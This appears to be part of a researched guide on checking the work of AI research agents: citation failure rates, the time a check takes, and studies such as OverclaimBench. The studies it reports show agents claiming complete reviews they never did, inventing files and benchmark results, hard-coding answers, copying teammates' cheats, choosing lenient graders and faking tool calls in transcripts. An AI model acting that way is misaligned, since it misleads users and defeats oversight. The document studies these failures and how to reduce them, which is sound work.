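Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented links conservative, but the true rates may be lower because their method counts a real page as invented if it vanished before anyone archived it. They also left out links to sites that refuse automated visits, but this can't have hidden many dead links, because 99.7% of a sample they opened in a real browser led to working sites.

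#### Do agents that cite more fail more?

Rao and colleagues report that the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. But Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the two agents' links, so the 10.7% mostly reflects Gemini. OpenAI's agent cited about 12 times as many links as GPT-4.1 and invented a smaller share.

A second test, with 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields, also had mixed results. GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question, of which 8.5% failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28, of which 9.4% failed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, of which 4.2% failed. These are different products, so the comparison can't show what would happen if one agent cited more. The number of links still matters to the reader, who would find about 21 dead links in an average report from Gemini's agent and four in one from OpenAI's.

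Dead links are fairly easy to prevent. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers. They report that failures fell below 1% for all three, including GPT-5.1, which started at 16.0%. Their table of final answers shows 2.4% for GPT-5.1 when links that were probably invented are counted along with dead pages, still a large improvement.

The tool can't help with pages that exist but won't open. In the second test, it could not classify about 20% of links. The researchers opened 600 of these in a browser and found that 57% led to paywalls, blocks on automated visitors or similar barriers. At that rate, barriers affect roughly one in nine of all the links tested. A person would get past some of them, but not the paywalls.

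Links that people choose also decay. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research that found half the links in US Supreme Court opinions no longer led to the material the court had cited. Some of those links presumably still open a page, so checking only whether a link opens would miss them.

### What a full check costs

To check a citation, the reader has to open the source, find the passage, read around it and compare it with the claim. If this takes four minutes, checking a report with 120 citations, roughly the number of links that Gemini's agent gave per question, would take eight hours.

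Checking takes less time if citations share sources. Suppose a reader spends three of the four minutes opening a source and getting oriented in it, and one comparing each claim. If the 120 citations point to only 30 sources, the check takes 30 × 3 + 120 × 1 = 210 minutes, or three and a half hours. Sharing seems to be common in reports from Asta, Ai2's research assistant. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found a median of 74 to 78 citations per report. In one example, 35 citations pointed to nine papers, which would take about an hour to check on these assumptions.

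Even peer reviewers overlook some citations for lack of time or expertise, according to those who took part in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026). A program is far cheaper, at about 1.1 US cents per citation in *Understanding before verifying* (2026), or $1.32 for a report with 120 citations. But the program needs the full text. In *RefVerifier*, Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026) found free full text for 57.6% of references, and their tool located the relevant passage in 68% of complete papers. If both rates held for 120 references, the tool would find the right passage for about 47 and leave 73 for a person to check.

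### What a sample of 20 can show

A reader with 80 minutes could check 20 of the 120 citations, chosen at random. If a share *p* of all citations is bad, the chance that the sample contains none of the bad ones is about (1 − *p*)^20:

| Share of citations that are bad | Chance that a sample of 20 contains none |
|---|---|
| 2% | 67% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 1% |

With a 5% error rate, a random sample of 20 citations has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of containing no bad ones. (For exactly six bad citations among 120, the chance is slightly lower, 33%.) By the same formula, the reader would have to check 59 citations to lower that chance to 5%, and checking that many takes almost four hours.

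A sample of 20 citations with no failures can't show that a report is sound, but it is reasonable evidence that fewer than about 14% of the citations are bad, since a higher rate would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. Samples are better at exposing bad reports. At the failure rates of 23% or more that Onweller and colleagues measured for commercial models, a sample of 20 would almost certainly contain a failure, though it would give only a rough idea of the rate. If three of the 20 fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

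A reader who checks a random sample of citations should not replace a paywalled source with one that opens. If 15 of 20 sampled citations are fine and the other five won't open, anywhere from 0% to 25% of the sample could be bad. If the report's main conclusion depends on one citation, the reader should check that one first, because a random sample of 20 out of 120 has only a one-in-six chance of including it.

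### Citing the passage

*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) timed people checking whether cited sources fully supported a piece of text. For summaries of several documents, they took 47 seconds when the citation pointed to whole documents and 22 seconds when it pointed to specific passages. For longer answers to questions, they took 59 and 35 seconds. Saving 25 seconds per citation would cut the time needed to check 120 citations by 50 minutes.

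The passages did not always contain enough support. In the summaries, the share of fully supported sentences fell from 89% to 80%, but in the longer answers it rose from 88% to 94%. Some of the sentences without full support had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the next sentence of the source. An agent could avoid this by quoting a little more than the minimum.

Citations also take longer to check when the agent departs from the source's wording. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had 31 people check answers written in different styles. Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer to check than direct quotations, and the most freely written answers took up to three times as long. Answers made of quotations were clumsier and longer, averaging 57 words, compared with 33 for answers that condensed the same sources. An agent could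 reasonably keep quotations for the claims that matter most.

These times are much shorter than four minutes. The system in *Attribute First, then Generate* worked from a fixed set of documents, so the timings leave out finding a source on the open web, logging in or dealing with a dead link. Four minutes is a guess that includes those steps, and a reader with a 300-page PDF could need far longer.

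Making answers faster to check can also make the checking less accurate. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a language model's answers were correct, some with the key facts highlighted. Highlighting cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds, but the share of wrong answers the students caught fell from 72% to 55%. The highlights marked facts in the question and the answer, not passages in an outside source, so the result may not fully apply to citations. It is still a good reason to compare a quoted passage with the claim instead of just noticing that it is there.

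### Do auditability measures capture the reader's effort?

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of how easy a research report is to audit:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to their sources |
| Provenance soundness | Share of claim–source pairs in which the source supports the claim |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses |
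| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

The shop's 300-page survey would get full marks on the first two formulas, since the claim has a source and the source supports it. The third has nothing to count if no other source disagrees. The proposed record for each source has a field for an excerpt, which would help if the agent filled it with the right passage, but none of the formulas uses it.

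The missing page number would increase audit effort, but a paywall or a dead link would not, because the definition assumes that the expert already has the cited sources. The average can also hide the worst cases. If nine claims take a minute each to check and one takes an hour, the average is 6.9 minutes.

Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources behind each claim. By that count, a claim that cites the 300-page survey, a single source, looks easier to check than one that links to four short passages, even though a reader might get through the four passages in two minutes. Rasheed and colleagues report no human timings that could test the estimate. The share of claims that someone without special access can settle in, say, five minutes would be more useful to readers. Claims that depend on paywalled sources would lower that share.

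### When the best source is hard to open

An agent could improve that figure by citing only free web pages, but a paywalled study is usually better evidence than a free blog post about it. According to *The machine use of human beings* (2026), 61% of the journal articles published in 2025 were open access. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) estimates that systems limited to open-access work may miss about half of the relevant literature, depending on the field.

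AI agents already miss many relevant articles when they search the literature. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested AI tools against 102 articles on a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. Two coding agents found 42 and 15 of them, and three online assistants found 40, 16 and 7. The tools missed some articles because of subscriptions and blocks on automated visitors. They missed others because one journal's publisher offers its older articles only as scanned images, which a text search can't read.

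An agent should therefore cite the best source and make it easier to check. For a paywalled study, it can quote the key sentence, give the printed page number, link to any free copy on the researcher's website, and add a second, open source that reports the same finding. For a web page, it can give the date and link to an archived copy. For a foreign-language source, it can put the original sentence beside the translation.

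A reader without access still can't rule out that the quotation was invented. But a colleague or librarian with a subscription can search for the exact words in a minute, which is much less work than reading the whole article.

The agent may not have got past the paywall either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) counts a literature search only if the agents retrieved and read the source. If an agent saw only the abstract, it should say so, or the reader may assume it read the whole study.

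## Reports of checks that were never carried out

A reader who can't check 120 citations may accept the agent's word that it checked them. Agents often write assurances like "all tests pass", "I reviewed every file" or "verified against the source", sometimes in a checklist with a tick beside each item, and these are just as easy to write when the checks were never done.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent which of the shop's 40 supplier contracts renew automatically. The agent replies, "I read all 40 contracts, and two renew automatically." It could have written the same reply after opening only 25. The owner can confirm the two contracts in a few minutes, but checking whether the agent missed any means reading the other 38, which is the job the owner delegated.

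The transcript would settle the question much faster, because an agent can't read a contract without its text appearing there. Other claims leave traces too:

| Claim in the report | What the transcript should contain |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | A full test run after the last edit, with no failures |
| "I reviewed every file" | The contents of each file, not just a list of file names |
| "Verified against the source" | The opened page, including the relevant passage |
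| An attached log or record | The command that produced it, with the same output |

In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had grown to 10. The error did no harm to the work itself. A false claim that a check found no problems is worse, because it can persuade the user to stop checking. Of the inaccurate claims that Yang and colleagues collected, 69.3% overstated how much of the task the agent had accomplished.

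Agents also make up the records themselves. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents broken tools or withheld files they needed, and found that agents would hide the problem and report success. For example, when a download failed, an agent could invent the file. Neely (2026), in *Give your agent a job it cannot finish*, writes that OpenAI reported on December 3 that its audits had found models fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

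A transcript can show that an agent ran a check without showing that the check was any good. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) found that coding agents declare a request done once their own tests pass, even if those tests miss a mistake. When Gupta asked agents whether code was correct, they were right 53% of the time. An agent that writes "I reviewed the code and it is correct" can therefore be honestly reporting a review that was almost no use.

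### OverclaimBench

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents claim to have read files they never opened. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks. In three, the agent looks for problems in a billing service, a payments service about to be released, or the configuration of a company's servers. In the other two, it vets 240 mathematical proofs or turns a software team's backlog into a plan.

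Each task involves between 100 and 519 files. The prompts ask the agent to explain how it scoped its review and don't pressure it to hide anything. The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs in total.

A program then searched each transcript for lines that occur in only one of the files. A file counted as opened if at least one of its unique lines had reached the agent. For each run with unopened files, an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's report with a list of the files it had and hadn't opened. The judge decided whether the agent had disclosed the unopened files, failed to mention them, or falsely claimed a complete review.

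Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%):

| Model | Runs with unopened files | Disclosed the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
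| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs, others 100) | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| All models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Smyth and colleagues combine the last two columns and call 80.4% of the incomplete runs misleading. The 52.8% in which the agent claimed a complete review are more clearly misleading than those in which it left the unread files out of its report. An agent planning a team's work can sensibly search the backlog for urgent items without reading every ticket. Omitting the unread files is still a fault, because the prompt asked about scope, but it is a lesser fault than claiming to have read them.

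In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Opus 5 told the user that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", after opening 175. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. Opus 5 did give a good report on the proofs, explaining that it had read 74 line by line and calling the largest unread group "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

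#### Missed defects

The researchers planted one to four defects, such as a billing service that stores full card numbers, in each set of files. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to spot it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

| What the agent did | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 42.0% |
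| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and disclosed it | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their gaps missed even more, partly because many of those runs were on the proofs, where defects were hard to spot. So skipping files makes a review worse, rather than the false claim itself. But the claim leads the user to believe that a second look is unnecessary.

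#### Subagents

An agent can often hand part of a job to subagents, which work separately and report back. Smyth and colleagues did 1,200 extra runs with six of the models, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

Subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600 and raised the share of planted defects that the agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But reports on incomplete reviews were misleading 93.8% of the time with subagents, compared with 80.7% without them. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. Subagents still help users overall, since these percentages work out to about 183 misleading reports in 600 runs with subagents and 276 without.

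The higher rate among the remaining reviews may have an innocent cause. If a subagent skips a file and reports that it has finished, the main agent has no direct record that the file was skipped. The main agent could compare the subagent's report with the list of files, but it may just repeat the claim.

#### How far to trust the rates

These rates probably overstate how often agents do this on ordinary jobs. The researchers made the tasks large because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Newer models have since replaced most of those they tested.

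The benchmark's measure is lenient in that it counts a review as complete if the model has seen at least one line of every file. GPT-5.6 Sol reported reading all 240 proofs after reading 57% of their lines, and this counted as a complete review. Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the text.

The researchers had the judge grade each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Most disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed a complete review or had only failed to mention the gap. A program determined which files the agent had opened, so the judge could go wrong only in interpreting the report.

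The method assumes the transcript is genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Some agents expected a grader to read their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

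### Overselling in everyday use

Ryan Greenblatt described similar behaviour in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026. It is one heavy user's account of his experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and does not count incidents.

On large, loosely specified jobs, Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then said it had finished. It tended to skip the trickier parts, especially those where a failure would be hard to detect. Its final message was often a long list of accomplishments, sometimes with checkmarks. If the message mentioned an omission at all, it might do so in a limitations section, without making clear that the user had asked for the skipped work. Greenblatt saw the problem less in Opus 4.6. He cautions that he gives agents unusually hard tasks and lets them run alone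 for a long time, so people who work closely with an agent on routine programming should see much less of it.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study inspired by the essay, supports that last point. Zhang used an LLM judge to look for overselling in real coding sessions. The judge found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. "Severe" means that the misconduct was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, so these figures leave out milder exaggeration. OverclaimBench's figure of 36% of all runs measures something different, because it counts any false claim of a complete review.

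AI developers have begun to track the problem in their system cards. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models report scores for "false completion claims", and the card for Opus 5 says that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

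After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI tried to fix this by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, yet on OverclaimBench their reports were misleading in 93.6% of incomplete runs, the highest rate of any developer's models. Perhaps the training taught them to admit when a task was impossible, but not when they had skipped part of a tedious one.

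### Lying, losing track or following a template

An agent might give a false account of its checks because it intends to mislead, because it lost track of what it did in a long session, or because it wrote the kind of summary that people usually write at the end of such a job. OverclaimBench counts a claim as false if the records of the agent's run contradict it, and does not try to establish intent.

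Poor memory explains only some of the cases. Every set of files in OverclaimBench fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, although Smyth and colleagues can't rule out context limits for the four open-weight models. Sonnet 5 had opened a single proof, so it had very little to lose track of. False claims of a complete review were also about equally common whether the agent had read under a tenth of the material or almost all of it. If agents were miscounting, these claims should be more common when they had missed only a few files.

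In one of Zhang's examples, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one that kept failing. It noted in its reasoning, "There's one test that I removed", and added that most of the core functionality was intact. Its summary for the user then included "Integration Tests Converted ✅" without disclosing the deletion in that item. An agent that knows about a problem and leaves it out is at least close to deceiving the user, even if it has persuaded itself that the omission is minor.

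Agents differ in what they admit when someone asks. Greenblatt found that if he asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the agent would immediately answer that it hadn't. He had not seen Anthropic's models lie directly and with obvious intent, and he suspects motivated reasoning more than a deliberate plan. But when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Agents may admit to unfinished work more readily than to cheating. Greenblatt's question also hints that the work is unfinished, so an agent that tends to agree with its user might say no without checking its work.

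Some evidence fits the idea that agents write the report that would normally follow such a job. In a side experiment, Smyth and colleagues gave a model one flawed proof to sign off. In some runs, the model approved the proof and described it with the flawed step corrected, without mentioning the change. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the flawed step was the only one without any. The model seems to have described the expected proof rather than the one it was given, though Smyth and colleagues offer this as an interpretation, not an established mechanism.

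Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study of coding sessions offers similar evidence. According to *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven* (2026), an AI-written article in Pipeline Mag, agents' reports drifted back towards the original plan most strongly in the sessions where the agent had abandoned that plan. The study's own validation check failed, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not call the reports false.

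A template would also explain why false claims were equally common however much the agent had read, because reviews normally open by stating what the reviewer read. But this evidence doesn't show that agents learned the habit from human writing, and training that rewards convincing reports could produce the same false claim. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the agent a list of the files it had opened, just before it writes its report. An agent that had lost track or was following a template should then correct itself. If it still claimed to have read everything, the claim would be much harder to explain as an innocent mistake.

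## Why agents produce such work

A language model first learns to predict text in a stage called pretraining. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a set of tests, another language model, or a model that predicts what people will approve.

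### What graders reward

Suppose a developer trains an agent on spreadsheet tasks, and the grader checks only whether the total is right. Suppose also that the agent gets the total right in 60% of attempts when it writes a formula and in 90% when it types in a number. Typing in a number earns more reward on average, so training will favour it.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports a cruder case from real training. On difficult machine-learning tasks, models shuffled the sample submission at random and handed it in as their solution.

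*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. Thirteen models worked on tasks such as searching logs or building a machine-learning pipeline. The environments had weak points like those in many public benchmarks, such as a file of precomputed answers near the data. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission and saw that it never loaded the trained model. The agent then made up plausible accuracy scores and submitted them with an empty model file, and the submission passed every automatic check.

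In the benchmark's headline result, DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero had a rate of 13.9%. The two models share an architecture and pretraining, but V3's later training relied mainly on imitating example answers, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Because everything after pretraining differs, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges.

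The gap is too large to be chance, and it appears in all four types of task, but the exact rates need some caution. The paper reports V3 rates of 0.4% to 0.8% on every type. These can't be simple counts, because each type had only ten instances of six steps, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%.

Among OpenAI's models, the cheating rate rose from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which was trained with much more reinforcement learning. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were also trained with reinforcement learning, and their rates were 0%. Reinforcement learning seems to raise the risk of cheating without making it inevitable.

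### Training on approval

People tend to approve of work that looks correct, so training a model on their approval can make it more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program.

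After the training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the work, although it was barely more correct. They also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers, up from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment. The question-answering model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. The programming model wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed the evaluators' tests. The researchers rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human judgement, so this half of the study is also an example of fitting visible tests.

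Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a larger effect in a simulated shop. When a small Llama model had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product did 20.9% of the time before approval training and 84.5% afterwards. They also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that the main change was that it stopped reporting the truth, rather than that it became confused about it.

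According to *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), approval training cut deception by up to 70% in cooperative conversations but often increased it in strategic ones such as negotiations.

Many developers now use a language model to grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and compared its grades with those of three stronger models. Early in training, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria the weak grader had newly credited. By the end, they rejected 65%. The weak grader often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or credited points the answer never made.

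A model can learn to claim success instead of doing the work. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that ended a science answer with "The response meets the rubric criteria" and got full marks. Late in training, 75.2% of its answers contained similar claims. When the researchers told the grader to give no credit for bare claims, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. This was a small model answering questions, not an agent, but an agent could plausibly learn to write "all tests pass" in the same way.

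Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a single flaw in the grader is enough to cause reward hacking. They trained a small model with a bonus added to its reward whenever it praised its own answer. The model learned to praise itself, and its score on a health benchmark fell from 42.8 to 36.1. The same training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

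### Keeping the best-scoring attempt

When a system keeps the highest-scoring of many attempts, as with the lookup-table compiler, an exploit can win even if it is rare. If 1% of attempts exploit a flaw in the grader, and those attempts score highest, the chance that the best of *n* attempts is one of them is 1 − 0.99^*n*:

| Attempts | Chance that an exploit wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
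| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that when a grader is choosing among attempts, a flaw in the grader matters only if it changes their ranking. A grader that gives every attempt ten points too many will still pick the right one.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly edits its best programs and won one task with an exploit. The task was to schedule 300 transactions as efficiently as possible, and the winning program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this exploit. When the researchers reran the programs and required all 300 transactions, the system's advantage over independent attempts fell from 5.06 times to 1.02 times.

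Automated searches that rewrite an agent's instructions or software have the same problem, as with the spreadsheet skill that came to favour typed values. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised the pass rate from an LLM judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), a search repeatedly produced agent set-ups that hard-coded patterns from the search's own test cases.

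### Difficult working conditions

Many of the invented results in the earlier examples followed an obstacle, such as a failed download. Thaman tested whether difficulty matters by giving agents harder versions of the same tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. R1-Zero's rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Sonnet 4.5's from 0% to 1.8%, though Sonnet 4.5's increase is small enough to be chance.

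Exploits also became more common in longer jobs, rising sharply at five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so the rise may be due more to the agent being unable to check its own work than to the length of the job.

Another group of researchers tested several of these conditions in 2026. They asked agents for a screenshot of a redesigned web page on a machine without a working browser. In 22 of 175 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro did not tell the user that its screenshot was a mock-up. The researchers also gave it a programming task with one faulty test. The model hard-coded the expected answer much more often when it would lose the whole score for failing that test than when it could earn partial credit. An instruction that accepts only complete success may have a similar effect.

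There is less evidence for lost context as a major cause, and OverclaimBench gives some against it.

### Copying other agents

Agents working in teams can pick up shortcuts from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

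When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work. 94% of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The accepted cheat could have shown agents how to pass the test, or suggested that cheating was allowed. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Approval therefore mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw the cheats in the record went on to cheat.

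Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

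Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not be true of Anthropic's models generally. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and no agent could pass the faulty test honestly, so agents would probably cheat less often in ordinary teams. An agent that inherits a project full of weakened tests might still treat weakening tests as accepted practice.

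### Deliberate gaming or a habit

If agents game checks deliberately, their behaviour should depend on whether they expect to be caught. In another test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, researchers asked it to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds without changing its appearance. The automatic check for both requirements was out of service. In two of 77 runs, the agent met the time limit by spoiling the chart and submitted it anyway. The researchers restarted one of these runs many times from just before the decision. When they added a message that the check was working again, the agent stopped submitting the spoiled chart. A message that the check was still out of service had little effect.

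Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, seemed to hide its shortcuts. The researchers let it choose how thoroughly a grader would review its work. It nearly always chose the review that would miss the problem after runs in which it had cheated, and the thorough one after an honest run. When they asked whether the task was complete, it acknowledged in its private reasoning that the task was incomplete in 92% of cases, but said so in its replies in only 33%.

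Other false reports look more like a habit of writing what a finished job would normally include. In another run of the chart task, the machine was overloaded and the timings varied widely. DeepSeek never measured a time under 150 milliseconds, but it roughly estimated 149 and submitted the work. It then reported a benchmark result that it had not measured, and did the same in 38 of 100 reruns. Its reasoning contained no plan to mislead anyone. A message that the automatic check was working again did not deter it from submitting the work, which it did in 55 of 57 reruns with the message and 73 of 96 without it.

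The researchers found misleading reports without a visible plan to mislead in five test set-ups covering 20 models. This is only weak evidence that the models did not intend to deceive, because a model's written reasoning can omit what drives its behaviour. In Thaman's benchmark, 28% of exploits came with no explicit justification, and the rest were usually justified on the grounds that the shortcut was efficient.

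If models have a general habit of filling gaps with plausible answers, it should also appear outside agent work. The researchers asked the 20 models how to use a command-line tool that does not exist. Models that invented instructions more often also tended to cheat more on the task with the faulty test. But the correlation came mainly from the models at either extreme, and a different measure of overconfidence gave a weaker, inconclusive result. The pattern could also reflect how much each developer cares about honesty, since OpenAI's and Google's models clustered at one end and Claude Opus 4.5 was at the other.

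Both explanations probably hold, sometimes for the same model. DeepSeek responded to the threat of a check when it knew it had spoiled the chart, but not when it had convinced itself the work was good enough. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant doesn't fit either explanation neatly, because it made claims with little regard for whether they were true.

### Changes that have reduced the behaviour

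| Change | What the researchers measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the grader's files, verify each step and limit file access (Thaman) | Runs with an exploit | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Guide the model's own drafts word by word before reinforcement learning, instead of having it copy finished answers (Wang, Shi and colleagues) | Answers with suspicious claims about themselves | 75.2% | 1.7% |
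| Use a stronger grader in training (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Newly credited medical criteria that better judges rejected | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Have one honest teammate warn the others (Vaid) | Agents that cheated | 76% | 15% |
| Add a note that the test is faulty (Vaid) | GPT-4.1 agents that copied an accepted cheat | 86% | 44% |

Thaman's protections barely changed the agents' success rate, which was 83.2% without them and 82.8% with them. They block known exploits without changing the model, so an agent may still find others. Limiting what an agent can edit also helps. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), models that could rewrite whole files exploited the grader more often, and more subtly, than models restricted to small edits.

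Giving the agent an honest alternative to cheating takes little effort and seems very effective. In the experiment with one faulty test, DeepSeek V4 Pro's hard-coding fell from 12.2% to 0.4% when it could ask the user a question. ImpossibleBench also found a large drop for GPT-5 once it could ask for human help. Warnings work less well if they come late. In Vaid's experiments, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record already contained an accepted cheat.

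A stronger grader can't make up for a poor rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges without the rubric preferred the original model even to the one trained with the stronger grader. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate.

Penalising cheating during training can also teach a model to hide it. Vaid cites research in which developers added a monitor of the model's reasoning to the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

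## Why readers believe citations, code and precise figures

Readers often accept a report because of features they can see at a glance, such as a link after a claim, a figure with a decimal place or a screen of code. Researchers call a feature a cue when people use it to judge quality they can't see directly.

The experiments below mostly used short answers, advice or abstracts. None gave people a whole report, workbook or program from a current agent, so they can show which cues sway readers but not how often readers accept a bad deliverable.

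### Citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people use a website to ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers. For some people, the numbers linked to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer. For others, the site picked the links at random from earlier participants' questions.

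Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was small enough to be chance. These averages mix relevant and random links. In the regression, random links raised trust by only about 0.13 points, probably too little to distinguish from chance, although the abstract reports this as an increase in trust. The analysis also treats the 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

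The page design supports the abstract's point better than the regression does. The address behind a citation appeared only when someone moved the mouse over the number, and people did this for fewer than one answer in ten. Otherwise, an answer with random links looked exactly like one with relevant links, so the random group's lower ratings were probably due mostly to chance differences between the people in the two groups.

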